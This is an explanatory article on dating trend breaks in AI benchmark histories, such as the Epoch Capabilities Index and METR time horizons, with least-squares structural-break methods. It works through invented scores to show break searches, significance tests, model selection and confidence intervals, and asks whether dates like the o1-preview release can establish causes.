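# Dating jumps in AI benchmark histories by least squares, and whether the dates reveal causes

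## Benchmark histories and what counts as a jump

A benchmark history lists the results of AI models on one test or index, in order of release date. Researchers use such histories to judge how fast AI is improving and whether the pace has changed. Since 2025, several groups have applied least-squares break-point methods to them. Econometricians developed these methods to search economic series for the date at which one straight trend gives way to another. Analysts have linked the dates they found in AI data to a new way of training models and to AI systems that help build their successors.

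### From test scores to a series

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, has 15 questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that, on the 2024 exams, the company's model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the questions and its newer model o1 solved 74% with one attempt per question. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. Scores therefore depend on the test procedure as well as the model, and two points on a chart are comparable only if the procedure stayed the same or someone has allowed for the difference.

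A single benchmark provides only a short history because most benchmarks soon saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the ceiling that they no longer separate strong models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual time to saturation at years or even months. Studies of longer trends therefore rely on two measures that cover longer periods.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single capability score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The scale has no maximum and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

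The time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it doubled roughly every seven months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). Steady doubling forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so analysts look for breaks in the logarithm of the time horizon.

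### Why analysts keep only the record-setters

Laboratories release many models that they do not intend as their best. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with two smaller, weaker versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026 the three score 150, 146 and 141. A trend line fitted to every model would depend partly on how many small models OpenAI chose to offer that day.

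The usual remedy is a frontier series, which keeps a model only if it beat every earlier model when it came out. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) drew its trend lines this way, and Epoch AI did the same in its first search for a break in the ECI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reduced 149 models to 17 points.

The filter causes problems besides the loss of data. A frontier series can only rise, so a slow period appears as a gap between points, never as a low score. The series is also biased towards lucky measurements. If a model sets a record because its score is three points too high, slightly better models released after it are left out. And because ordinary least squares gives each point equal weight, a month with three records counts three times as much as a month with one. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) addressed this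 last problem by also fitting daily values interpolated between records, and by trying a series of main numbered releases from three large laboratories. Its broad conclusions held up.

### What is unusual about these series

A frontier series is very short for the statistical methods applied to it. Fifty years of quarterly economic data contain 200 observations, while a benchmark history often has between 10 and 40. Epoch AI had 17, and Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models over six years. Adding or removing one model can change the result.

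The points are also unevenly spaced. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had held the lead for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The series therefore has a single point for most of 2023. If the trend changed during those months, the frontier data provide almost no basis for dating the change to spring rather than autumn.

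Successive points in a benchmark history often come from different companies. Of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, OpenAI made ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. The gap between one record and the next may therefore reflect differences between two largely unrelated training programmes, and a change in slope may mean only that a faster-moving company has taken the lead.

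Kwa and colleagues dated each model by the day its laboratory first announced it publicly, which comes after training by a lag that outsiders rarely know. Even the release date can be doubtful. In the data behind its first break estimate, Epoch AI listed Gemini 1.5 Pro once, on 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September 2026 data list two versions, one from May 2024 with a score of 127.2 and one from September 2024 with a score of 132.7. This change moves a score of about 132 four months later, in a series where analysts want to date a break to the month.

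The scores are estimates, and they change. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can shift the score of a model nobody has retested. The 90% interval for GPT-4 in the September 2026 data runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which includes the central score of every record-setter up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fifteen months later. METR also revises its estimates. When it enlarged its set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. Some of this error does not harm a trend estimate. Kwa and colleagues note that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers all the time horizons together, and they trust the slope of their line more than any one model's position on it.

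### Three meanings of "jump"

People use the word "jump" for a single outstanding model, a lasting shift in level, or a change in slope. The invented scores below illustrate these three meanings. Ten models are released at equal intervals, and each would score two points more than the last if there were no jump.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
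| No jump | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 116 | 118 |
| One outstanding model | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 114 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 116 | 118 |
| Level shift | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 114 | 116 | 118 | 120 | 122 | 124 |
| Slope change | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 110 | 114 | 118 | 122 | 126 | 130 |

One model scores six points above the trend, and later releases return to it. This is not a break, because the trend's level and slope have not changed. But a frontier series includes only records, so releases 6, 7 and 8 drop out and the chart shows a rise to 114, a long gap and then 116. GPT-4 looks like this in Epoch AI's data. It scores 126.2, and the next record, 126.5, came almost a year later from Claude 3 Opus.

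With a level shift, the trend moves up by six points and stays there, while progress continues at two points per release. A slope change alters the rate itself, here from two points per release to four, a slope ratio of 2. In the table, the old and new lines meet at release 4, which makes this slope change a kink. Real series can combine the two kinds of break. Epoch AI found in its 2026 report that two separate lines best described the ECI, with a one-off jump from the older models to the newer kind and faster progress afterwards.

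Forecasters need to know whether a jump is a level shift or a slope change, because the two lead to different forecasts. Ten releases later, at release 20, the undisturbed trend would be at 138, the level shift at 144 and the slope change at 170. Published forecasts use estimates of pace directly. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put that figure into its own model, and all six of its authors expected an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027.

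Later scores are needed to tell the three apart. The outstanding model and the level shift both score 114 at release 5. The level shift and the slope change have the same score at release 7 and are still only four points apart at release 9. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent leading models extend about three points to either side, so a real series could stay ambiguous for longer. The latest ECI record is ambiguous in this way. Claude Fable 5.2 took the frontier to 174 in November 2026, and Globaia leaves open whether this was a one-off or the start of a steeper climb.

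### Training methods and the date of o1-preview

Most proposed explanations for breaks concern how laboratories train their models. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because software can check the answers.

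A reasoning model is one trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, along with a smaller model, o1-mini. Users had already spent a couple of years getting similar behaviour from ordinary models by asking them to think step by step, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes the new models as a specialised extension of that technique. OpenAI reported that o1's results improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think on each question.

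Reinforcement learning then took up a growing share of training. DeepSeek reported using about 2.7 million processor-hours to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model released in December 2024, and 0.1 million for all later training, according to Epoch AI's notes on training compute. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning used between 10% and 100% as much compute as pretraining. By the time Transformer published *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models went through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

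Many analysts therefore compare the breaks they find with 12 September 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in summer 2024 at 130.0, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6. (o1-preview scored 135.8 and never held the record.) The line through the non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year, so the step equalled roughly a year of progress at the old rate. But several changes happened around that date. Epoch AI cautions that over the same few months laboratories were making heavier use of reinforcement learning, their models were starting to write out their reasoning, and the computing power used for each answer was growing.

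For any series of this kind, we can ask when the trend changed and whether we can infer the cause from the date. In the best-known case, the date alone does not establish the cause. Epoch AI found a break in the ECI on 8 April 2024, five months before the public could use a reasoning model.

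## How least squares finds a break date

Epoch AI found its date of 8 April 2024 by searching through possible break dates. In this kind of search, an analyst first chooses a form for the trend, then splits the series at each allowed date, fits each side, and keeps the split with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the fit and the data. An analyst can do this by hand on a short series.

### One break in eight scores

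Suppose that eight models, released one after another, score 40, 42, 41, 43, 47, 52, 51 and 53, and that scores would stay level except for a single jump. The level that fits a group of models best by least squares is their average score. Without a break, all eight models share one level, 46.1, and the squared distances of their scores from it add up to 196.9. This total is the sum of squared residuals (SSR).

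With the break after model 4, the first four scores average 41.5 and differ from that average by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 points, so their SSR is 5. The last four average 50.75 and have an SSR of 20.75, which brings the total to 25.75. The first row of the table gives this total for every split that leaves at least two models on each side.

| Total SSR | No break | After model 2 | After model 3 | After model 4 | After model 5 | After model 6 |
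|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 196.9 | 126.8 | 70.8 | 25.75 | 31.2 | 104.8 |
| Model 5 rescored as 46 | 196.0 | 129.3 | 76.0 | 34.0 | 23.2 | 100.0 |

Least squares puts the break after model 4, where the total squared error is smallest, so the break lies somewhere between the releases of models 4 and 5. Every day in that gap fits the data equally well.

In the second row, model 5 scores 46 instead of 47, and the break moves to the other side of it. Model 5 sits about halfway between the old level and the new one, so a small change in its score can move it from one group to the other. Here the break moves when the score drops below about 46.7, a third of a point less than the original. The margin of error on a recent ECI score is many times larger than that.

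Dates with an SSR close to the lowest therefore matter as much as the best date, and plotting the SSR against every candidate date shows them all. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides on forecasting, gives two such plots for American GDP since 1960. For a break in the size of the economy's fluctuations, the curve has a sharp V-shaped minimum in the second half of 1983. For a break in the equation that forecasts growth, the minimum is in the last quarter of 1980 but is poorly defined, which Hansen reads as a sign of a weak break or none. The eight scores fall between these cases. Their curve rules out a break after model 2 or model 6, but the SSR is nearly the same for a break after model 4 as for one after model 5.

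### Sloping lines and the general model

Most benchmark histories rise even when nothing unusual happens, so a flat level is the wrong shape for them. The usual model has a sloping line on each side of the break:

score = a₁ + b₁ × release date + error, up to the break

score = a₂ + b₂ × release date + error, after the break

The search works as before, except that the analyst fits a line to each side instead of taking an average. The slope, the level or both can change at the break.

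Changing the form of the trend can change the conclusion. A single sloping line with no break, rising by about two points per model, fits all eight scores with an SSR of 18.7, lower than the 25.75 of the best pair of flat levels. Most of the apparent jump was therefore a steady climb. Two separate lines reduce the SSR further, to 8.1 with a break after model 4 and 8.2 with a break after model 5, so the two break dates fit almost equally well.

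The general form of the model comes from two econometricians, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed the statistical theory for any number of breaks. Their equation is:

yₜ = xₜ′β + zₜ′δⱼ + uₜ, for t = Tⱼ₋₁ + 1, …, Tⱼ

Here yₜ is the score of model t and uₜ is its error. The breaks T₁, T₂ and so on divide the series into segments, numbered by j. The terms in z have coefficients δ that differ between segments, while the terms in x have coefficients β that stay the same. If each segment has its own sloping line, z contains a constant and the release date, and x is empty. An analyst who believes that the level jumped but the pace never changed would move the release date into x and use the whole series to estimate a single slope. Casini and Perron (2018), in their survey *Structural Breaks in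 Time Series*, note that holding coefficients fixed in this way can make both the estimates and the tests more precise. The gain depends on those coefficients actually being constant.

### The minimum segment length

A line passes exactly through any two points, so if the search could place a break two models from the end, the last segment would have an SSR of zero however noisy the scores were. The split would then look better than it is. Break-point programs therefore require a minimum number of observations, which Bai and Perron write as h, in every segment.

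Hansen recommends searching only from 15% to 85% of the way through the sample. With 200 quarters of economic data, this leaves at least 30 quarters on each side of the break. Epoch AI's first frontier series has only 17 observations, and 15% of 17 is 2.55. A line fits any two points exactly, so the practical minimum is three models on each side. The break can then fall after any model from the 3rd to the 14th, which leaves 12 of the 16 possible dates. Even three models are few for estimating a line, which has two parameters.

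Under this rule, the search cannot detect a recent speed-up in AI until the new trend includes three record-setters. Three records may span more than a year, as they did around GPT-4, or arrive within a month. Hansen notes that such tests have little power to detect breaks near the end of a sample, which is the critical period for forecasting.

A longer minimum segment protects against accidental fits but hides short episodes. In the working-paper version of their article, Bai and Perron (1995) tried their method on 103 quarters of American real interest rates, with a minimum of seven quarters and up to five breaks. They found two breaks. The average rate fell by 3.16 percentage points in late 1972 and rose by 7.44 points in late 1980. A minimum of 15% of the sample, or 16 quarters, would also have allowed both dates, because they are eight years apart and well inside the sample. The choice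 matters more when breaks are close together. In a series of 17 models, a minimum of three allows at most four breaks.

### Searching for several breaks at once

The number of possible combinations of break dates grows quickly with the number of breaks. Five breaks can divide 200 observations in about 2.5 billion ways if segments can be any length. But these combinations all reuse the same segments, and a series of T observations contains only T(T + 1)/2 of them, or 20,100 when T is 200. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, described an algorithm that uses this fact to find the best combination for any number of breaks.

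The algorithm first tabulates the SSR of every permitted segment. The table below gives these values for the eight original scores, with a flat level fitted to each segment and at least two models per segment.

| First model | Last: 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 102.8 | 142.9 | 196.9 |
| 2 | | 0.5 | 2.0 | 20.75 | 82.0 | 112.0 | 154.0 |
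| 3 | | | 2.0 | 18.7 | 70.75 | 92.8 | 124.8 |
| 4 | | | | 8.0 | 40.7 | 50.75 | 68.8 |
| 5 | | | | | 12.5 | 14.0 | 20.75 |
| 6 | | | | | | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | | | | | | | 2.0 |

Filling the table takes little computation because the computer does not have to fit each segment afresh. When a segment grows by one observation, its SSR rises by the square of the recursive residual, which measures how far the new observation lies from the value predicted from the earlier ones.

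The total squared error for any set of breaks is then the sum of the table entries for the segments it creates. For example, a single break after model 4 gives a squared error of 5.0 for models 1 to 4 and 20.75 for models 5 to 8, a total of 25.75.

To find the best pair of breaks, the algorithm first solves a smaller problem: the best single break within the first four models, within the first five, and within the first six. It then adds the cost of the final segment to each answer. Write S(r, n) for the lowest SSR that r breaks can achieve in the first n observations, and SSR(i, n) for the table entry from observation i to observation n. The rule is:

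S(r, n) = the smallest value of S(r − 1, j) + SSR(j + 1, n), for j from r × h to n − h

In the eight-score series, the last break can come after model 4, 5 or 6.

- If it comes after model 4, the best earlier break is after model 2. The first four models then cost 4.0 and the last four 20.75, a total of 24.75.
- If it comes after model 5, the best earlier break is after model 3. The first five models cost 10.0 and the last three 2.0, a total of 12.0.
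- If it comes after model 6, the best earlier break is after model 4. The first six models cost 17.5 and the last two 2.0, a total of 19.5.

The best pair of breaks is after models 3 and 5. For three breaks, the algorithm would store the best pair for each possible end point and repeat the step. Because every stage keeps the best answer for each end point, the algorithm finds the global minimum, which is the lowest SSR of any set with that many breaks.

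The best single break, after model 4, is not part of the best pair. An analyst who found that break first, kept it and then looked for a second would have stopped at 19.5, with breaks after models 4 and 6. Econometricians use this one-at-a-time method, and for many kinds of data it finds all the true dates if the sample is large enough. Casini and Perron report that this result fails for breaks in a linear trend, an exception that bears directly on AI progress. The method also saves no meaningful computing time on a benchmark history. With 17 models and a minimum segment of three, there are only 45 pairs of breaks, and a laptop can check them all immediately.

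### Testing whether there is a break at all

The search always returns a date, because one of the totals in the list has to be the smallest. Splitting the data also lowers the SSR almost every time, since two lines can always reproduce the single line and so never fit worse. A lower SSR is therefore not evidence of a break until we know how large a fall would occur by chance.

When the date is known in advance, the Chow test answers this. It compares the fall in the SSR with the scatter that remains:

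F = [(SSR without a break − SSR with the break) / q] ÷ [SSR with the break / (n − m)]

Here q is the number of coefficients that may change, n is the number of observations, and m is the number of coefficients in the broken model. For the eight scores, with flat levels and a break after model 4, the fall is 171.1 and F is 39.9. With sloping lines, F is 2.6.

An analyst can use the Chow test if the date comes from outside the data. For example, an analyst could test 12 September 2024 alone because OpenAI released o1-preview that day. The analyst could not use the test on a date chosen because the chart bends there, since choosing it that way already involves searching the data for a break.

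When the break date is unknown, the standard procedure is the sup-F test, which calculates F at every candidate date and takes the largest value. The largest of a dozen F values tends to be higher than one chosen in advance, so the threshold for significance must also be higher. The usual way of deriving the threshold doesn't work here, because it requires every quantity in the model to have a true value, and the break date has none if no break exists.

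The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the thresholds by simulation in 1993. The values below are for a 5% significance level and apply to F multiplied by q. They come from a corrected table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*.

| Part of the series searched | One coefficient may change | Two coefficients may change |
|---|---|---|
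| The midpoint only | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| 25% to 75% | 7.87 | 10.78 |
| 15% to 85% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| 5% to 95% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

Searching for a break over the middle 70% of the series roughly doubles the test statistic needed for significance. Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, an introduction to a program for fitting broken lines, warns that classical tests for a change of slope, which ignore the search, reject a true null hypothesis three to five times as often as they should. A nominal 5% risk of a false alarm is then really 15% to 25%.

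For flat levels, the eight scores give 39.9, far above 8.68. For sloping lines they give 5.2, which is below even the threshold for a single date. Both results are correct, but they test different null hypotheses. The first rejects the hypothesis that all eight models share one level, which would also be false if scores climbed steadily. The previous section's ten-model series has no jump, yet it gives an F of 25 for a jump in level after model 5. The null hypothesis has to be a trend that could plausibly have produced the data without a break.

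The standard tables assume that the explanatory variables do not trend, and Bai and Perron exclude trending variables from their tests for the same reason. In a benchmark history the explanatory variable is time, which always trends, so the table's threshold of 11.72 was not derived for testing a change of slope in such a history. Casini and Perron describe tests designed for trends, including versions that remain valid when errors carry over from one observation to the next.

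The other problem is sample size. Hansen tested for a break in the GDP forecasting equation, using about 200 quarters of data and allowing seven coefficients to change. The statistic was 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72, and the standard theory gave a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then calculated the p-value by creating random series that had no break but resembled the real one in their explanatory variables and scatter, running the whole search on each, and counting how often the largest statistic matched or exceeded the real one. The p-value rose to 0.106, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant.

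The standard theory can be this inaccurate with 200 observations, so it should not be trusted with 17. Simulation suits benchmark histories well because an analyst can keep the actual release dates, with their gaps and clusters, and add random errors to a single steady trend. But Hansen's version assumes that the errors are unrelated to each other, which is doubtful when several consecutive records come from one company and build on the same base model.

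### Choosing the number of breaks

A test for one break can find no break in a series that has two. If progress speeds up and later returns to its old pace, any single split leaves fast and slow stretches mixed on at least one side, so it may hardly improve the fit.

Bai and Perron's sequential test adds one break at a time. Given a model with some number of breaks, the analyst searches each segment for another and picks the one that lowers the SSR most. If the drop is large enough relative to the scatter, the analyst keeps the break and repeats the search. The threshold rises each round because more segments give more chances to find a large drop by accident. Casini and Perron warn against applying the procedure mechanically, since in several cases it stops too early. They advise first testing no breaks against an unspecified number up to a maximum such as five. If that test finds evidence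 of breaks, the sequential test can start from one or more.

The number of breaks a model allows can change their estimated dates, and with them the apparent cause. The economists Alogoskoufis and Smith found a single break in British inflation in 1967, after which high inflation tended to persist from one year to the next. They attributed it to the end of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. Bai and Perron reanalyzed the same annual data and also got 1967 with a one-break model, but the test for one break was not significant at any conventional level. The test for two breaks was significant at 5%, and the estimated dates were 1973 and 1980. The 1973 break coincides with the first oil price shock. The main change was in the level of inflation, with no sign that its persistence had risen.

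The other common approach gives each model a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, and then picks the model with the lowest score. For a series of T observations, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is:

BIC = ln(SSR / T) + p × ln(T) / T

Here p counts every coefficient and every break date. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has the same form with 2 in place of ln(T). Bai and Perron advise against AIC because it tends to choose models that are too complicated. With 200 observations, ln(T) is 5.3, so BIC is much stricter than AIC. With 17 observations ln(T) is 2.8, and with eight it is 2.1, almost the same as AIC's 2. BIC therefore loses most of its advantage in short series like benchmark histories.

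The eight scores show how little the criterion can settle at that length.

| Model of the eight scores | SSR | p | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 196.9 | 1 | 3.46 |
| Two levels, break after model 4 | 25.75 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Three levels, breaks after models 3 and 5 | 12.0 | 5 | 1.71 |
| One sloping line | 18.7 | 2 | 1.37 |
| Two sloping lines, break after model 4 | 8.1 | 5 | 1.31 |

Among the models with flat levels, BIC is lower for three levels than for two, as one would expect when steps approximate a slope. Sloping lines do better, and two lines narrowly beat one, although the F-statistic for that break was unremarkable. Under a stricter criterion by Liu, Wu and Zidek, which Bai and Perron also consider, one line beats two, with a score of 1.49 against 1.86 (lower is better). After seeing this criterion's results on British inflation, Bai and Perron suspected that it may be too severe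 in small samples. With eight observations, whether a break is selected depends on the choice of penalty.

### Lines that meet and lines that do not

So far the lines on either side of a break have been free to start and end anywhere. The alternative is to force them to meet, so that the trend bends without jumping. The model is then a single equation:

score = a + b × release date + c × (time since the kink) + error

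The time since the kink is zero for every model released before it. The slope is b before the kink and b + c afterwards. This regression has one fewer coefficient than two separate lines, because the second line must start where the first one ends.

Muggeo's program, *segmented*, fits such models without trying every date. The user starts by guessing where the kink is. The program fits two lines that may be some distance apart at that point, then divides the gap between them by the difference in their slopes to work out how far to move the kink. It repeats this step until the gap closes. In Muggeo's example, on how the risk of Down syndrome changes with the mother's age, the program moved from a starting guess of 25 years to a kink at 31.1 in five rounds. The method can settle on a date that fits better than those nearby but isn't the best overall, so Muggeo recommends trying several starting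 guesses.

The same example shows that a restriction can shift the estimate. The risk was almost flat before the kink. When Muggeo forced it to be exactly flat, the kink moved to 31.5 years and its standard error fell from 0.72 to 0.55 because of the added assumption, not new data.

Bai and Perron's algorithm cannot fit joined lines, as Estima, which makes the statistics program RATS, warns its users. The algorithm relies on a table in which each segment's SSR does not depend on the other segments. When lines must meet, the fit of one segment depends on where its neighbour ends, so adding the table's entries no longer gives the total SSR. An analyst fitting a single kink can instead try every date.

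The choice between separate and joined lines can move the estimated date a long way, as two of the invented ten-model series from the previous section show. In the level-shift series, separate lines fit perfectly and correctly put the break after release 4. Joined lines cannot jump, so they spread the jump over several releases as a steeper slope. The best joined fit with its kink at a release rises by 3.4 points per release up to release 6 and by 2.1 afterwards. An analyst who trusted this fit would report a slowdown after release 6, two releases later than the actual break, even though the underlying pace never changed.

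Separate lines, by contrast, can leave the date of a slope change ambiguous. In the slope-change series, joined lines correctly place the kink at release 4. Separate lines fit perfectly whether the break comes after release 3 or after release 4, because release 4 lies on both lines. With real data, small errors in the scores would determine which of the two dates fits better.

Perron and Zhu (2005), in *Structural breaks with deterministic and stochastic trends*, compared searches for a change of slope that allow a jump with searches that don't, and found that the two behave differently. Harvey and Leybourne (2013), in *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change*, illustrate one of the effects. They simulated 10,000 series in which only the slope changed, halfway through, and dated the break with a model that also allowed a jump. The estimated dates formed two clusters,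 one a little before the true date and one a little after. When the simulated series contained both a jump and a change of slope, the two clusters became lopsided.

An analyst who knows which kind of break to expect can therefore pick the better model, but with benchmark histories the analyst usually has to work out the kind of break as well as its date. Fitting both models and reporting both dates takes little extra work and guards against relying on the wrong one. On the eight original scores, fitting separate lines puts the break between AI models 4 and 5, while fitting joined lines puts the kink at AI model 3.

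The two models also differ in whether the exact date of the break affects the fit. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates in its search for a break in the ECI. With separate lines, every date between two consecutive releases gives the same SSR because it divides the models into the same two groups, so trying more than one date per gap adds nothing. With joined lines, moving the kink by a day changes the fit slightly, so the search can return a particular day even when no model came out for months on either side of it. That day depends on the assumption that progress followed two straight lines through the gap between releases.

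## How precisely a break date can be known

A search with joined lines can return a single day as the break date, but many other days usually fit almost as well. The width of this range of days matters because researchers use break dates to look for causes, as *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) points out. If the range contains two possible causes, the estimated date is not evidence for one over the other.

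The precision of estimated break dates can vary widely within one series. Lecture notes from the University of Washington report several breaks in a currency's forward discount, the gap between its price for later delivery and its price today. One break is dated to April 1994, with a confidence interval from March to May 1994. Another is dated to February 1991, but its interval runs from September 1977 to August 1991 and includes the estimated dates of two other breaks.

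### Why there is no ordinary standard error

For an average or a slope, the SSR is a smooth curve with its minimum at the best estimate. The standard error comes from the curvature at that minimum, and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors covers the true value about 95% of the time. For the date of a level shift, the SSR changes only when moving the date puts a model on the other side of the break, so it moves in steps and has no curvature to give a standard error.

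We can still work out how far off the date is likely to be. Suppose scores jump up at some point, and compare the true date with a date j models too late. To keep things simple, treat the two levels as known. The late date assigns j models to the lower level when they belong to the upper one, which changes the SSR by:

j × shift² + 2 × shift × (sum of those j models' errors)

A date j models too late fits better than the true date only if the errors of those j models sum to less than −j × shift / 2. If the shift equals one standard deviation of the noise, this happens 31% of the time for a date one model late, 16% for four models late, and 2% for 16 models late. Doubling the shift cuts the range of plausible dates to a quarter, so the chance falls to 16% at one model late and 2% at four.

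The formula contains only the models between the two dates. A hundred more models at either end of the series would improve the estimates of the two levels, but would not help to decide which side of the break a model in the middle belongs on. The error in the date therefore stays at about the same number of models however long the series grows, so it shrinks as a share of the series. An error of 11 models is 11% of a series of 100 and about 1% of a series of 1,000. In econometric terms, least squares estimates the break fraction consistently but not the break date.

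Another year of benchmark results does little to pin down the date of a past level shift. Retesting the models released around the break helps more, as does adding back the models that the frontier filter removed from those months.

### The width of the interval

In *Least Squares Estimation of a Shift in Linear Processes*, Bai (1993) derived the distribution of the estimated break date. As we move away from the true date, the errors add up to a random walk while the penalty for misplacing the break grows steadily. The estimate is the date where the random walk exceeds the penalty by the most. The resulting distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. If one unit is the noise variance divided by the squared shift, half of the estimates fall within 1.5 units of the true date and 95% fall within 11. The 95% range is therefore about seven times as wide as the 50% range, compared with about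 three times for a normal distribution. The economists Stock and Watson reported a 67% interval for the date at which American growth became steadier, because the 95% interval would have been very wide.

Bai (1997), in *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models*, extended the method to regressions and gave a formula for the distribution. For a level shift with steady, independent noise, the 95% interval extends on each side of the estimated date by:

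11 × noise variance / shift²

*Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks* (Eo and Morley, 2015) gives the same figure as a total length of about 22. A break falls between whole observations, so the analyst rounds the result down and adds one.

| Shift, in standard deviations of the noise | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models on each side, by the formula | 44 | 11 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
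| After rounding | 45 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In Epoch AI's series of 17 models, a shift of one standard deviation would give an interval longer than the whole series, so the data could not date it. A shift of two standard deviations would leave about seven possible positions for the break. Those positions might span less than a year in a period when the lead changed every few weeks, but the gap after GPT-4 alone adds almost a year to any interval that includes it.

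For the eight invented scores in the previous section, the shift is 9.25 points and the residual variance is 4.29 (the SSR of 25.75 divided by six). The formula gives a margin of 0.55 of a model, which rounds to one, so the break could come after model 3, 4 or 5. The interval is narrow because the shift is about 4.5 times the residual standard deviation, far larger than most shifts in real data, and because the calculation assumes the scores were level on both sides of the break.

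Uncertainty about the break date also makes the size of the change uncertain. In large samples this makes no practical difference, because putting a few models on the wrong side of the break barely alters the average of a long segment. Software therefore usually calculates the standard errors of levels and slopes as if the date were known. *sysbreak* (2026), which describes a program for finding breaks in several equations at once, does this too. The practice is risky with short series. When we fit two sloping lines to the eight scores, a break after model 4 gives slopes of 0.8 and 1.7 points per model, so the pace roughly doubles. A break after model 5 fits almost equally well but gives slopes of 1.5 and 0.5, so the pace falls to a third. An analyst who reports a slope ratio should check whether it holds across all the plausible dates.

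### Slope changes

A kink is easier to date than a level shift in one respect: more data does help. If the lines must meet, moving the kink a month earlier raises the whole of the later line, so every later model carries some information about the date. The fit also changes smoothly as the kink moves, which is why Muggeo's program can report a standard error. For evenly spaced models with a kink in the middle and independent errors, it is roughly:

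4 × noise standard deviation / (change in slope × √number of models)

Suppose progress speeds up from 8 to 16 points a year, scores scatter around the trend by 2 points, and there are eight models on each side of the break. The standard error of the break date is then three months, and the 95% interval extends about six months either side of the estimate. Four times as many models would halve the interval. Even a doubling of the pace would therefore be hard to date to a particular season with the number of record-setting models in most benchmark histories.

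This calculation depends on the lines meeting. If the trend may also jump, the analyst must again decide which side of the break each nearby model belongs on. Bai's method allows for trends, but Casini and Perron report that its approximation works poorly when the slope of a linear trend changes. The approximation assumes that the shift shrinks as the sample grows, and they cite evidence that a theory with a fixed shift works better for trends.

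### When the break is small

Bai assumed that the shift shrinks slowly as the sample grows because, with a fixed shift, the distribution of the estimated date depends on the exact distribution of the errors, which nobody knows. The assumption removes this dependence. But it also keeps the break large enough for a test to detect it with near certainty, so the theory covers cases where the break obviously exists and only its date is in doubt.

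Elliott and Müller tested confidence intervals for a break date when the existence of the break is also in doubt, in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break* (2004). They simulated 10,000 series of 100 observations, each with a level shift in the middle, and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true date.

| Shift, in standard deviations of the noise | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
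|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a 5% test detects the break | 43% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Bai: interval contains the true date | 70% | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| Bai: average length | 54 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Elliott and Müller: set contains the true date | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Elliott and Müller: average length | 78 | 42 | 22 | 15 |

With a shift of 0.8, the test almost always finds the break, but Bai's interval misses the date 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The interval does worse when the break is nearer one end of the series, missing 15% of the time when the same shift comes a fifth of the way through. One reason is that the formula for the interval uses the estimated shift. Least squares picks the split with the clearest contrast between the two sides, so it tends to overestimate a small shift, which makes the interval too short.

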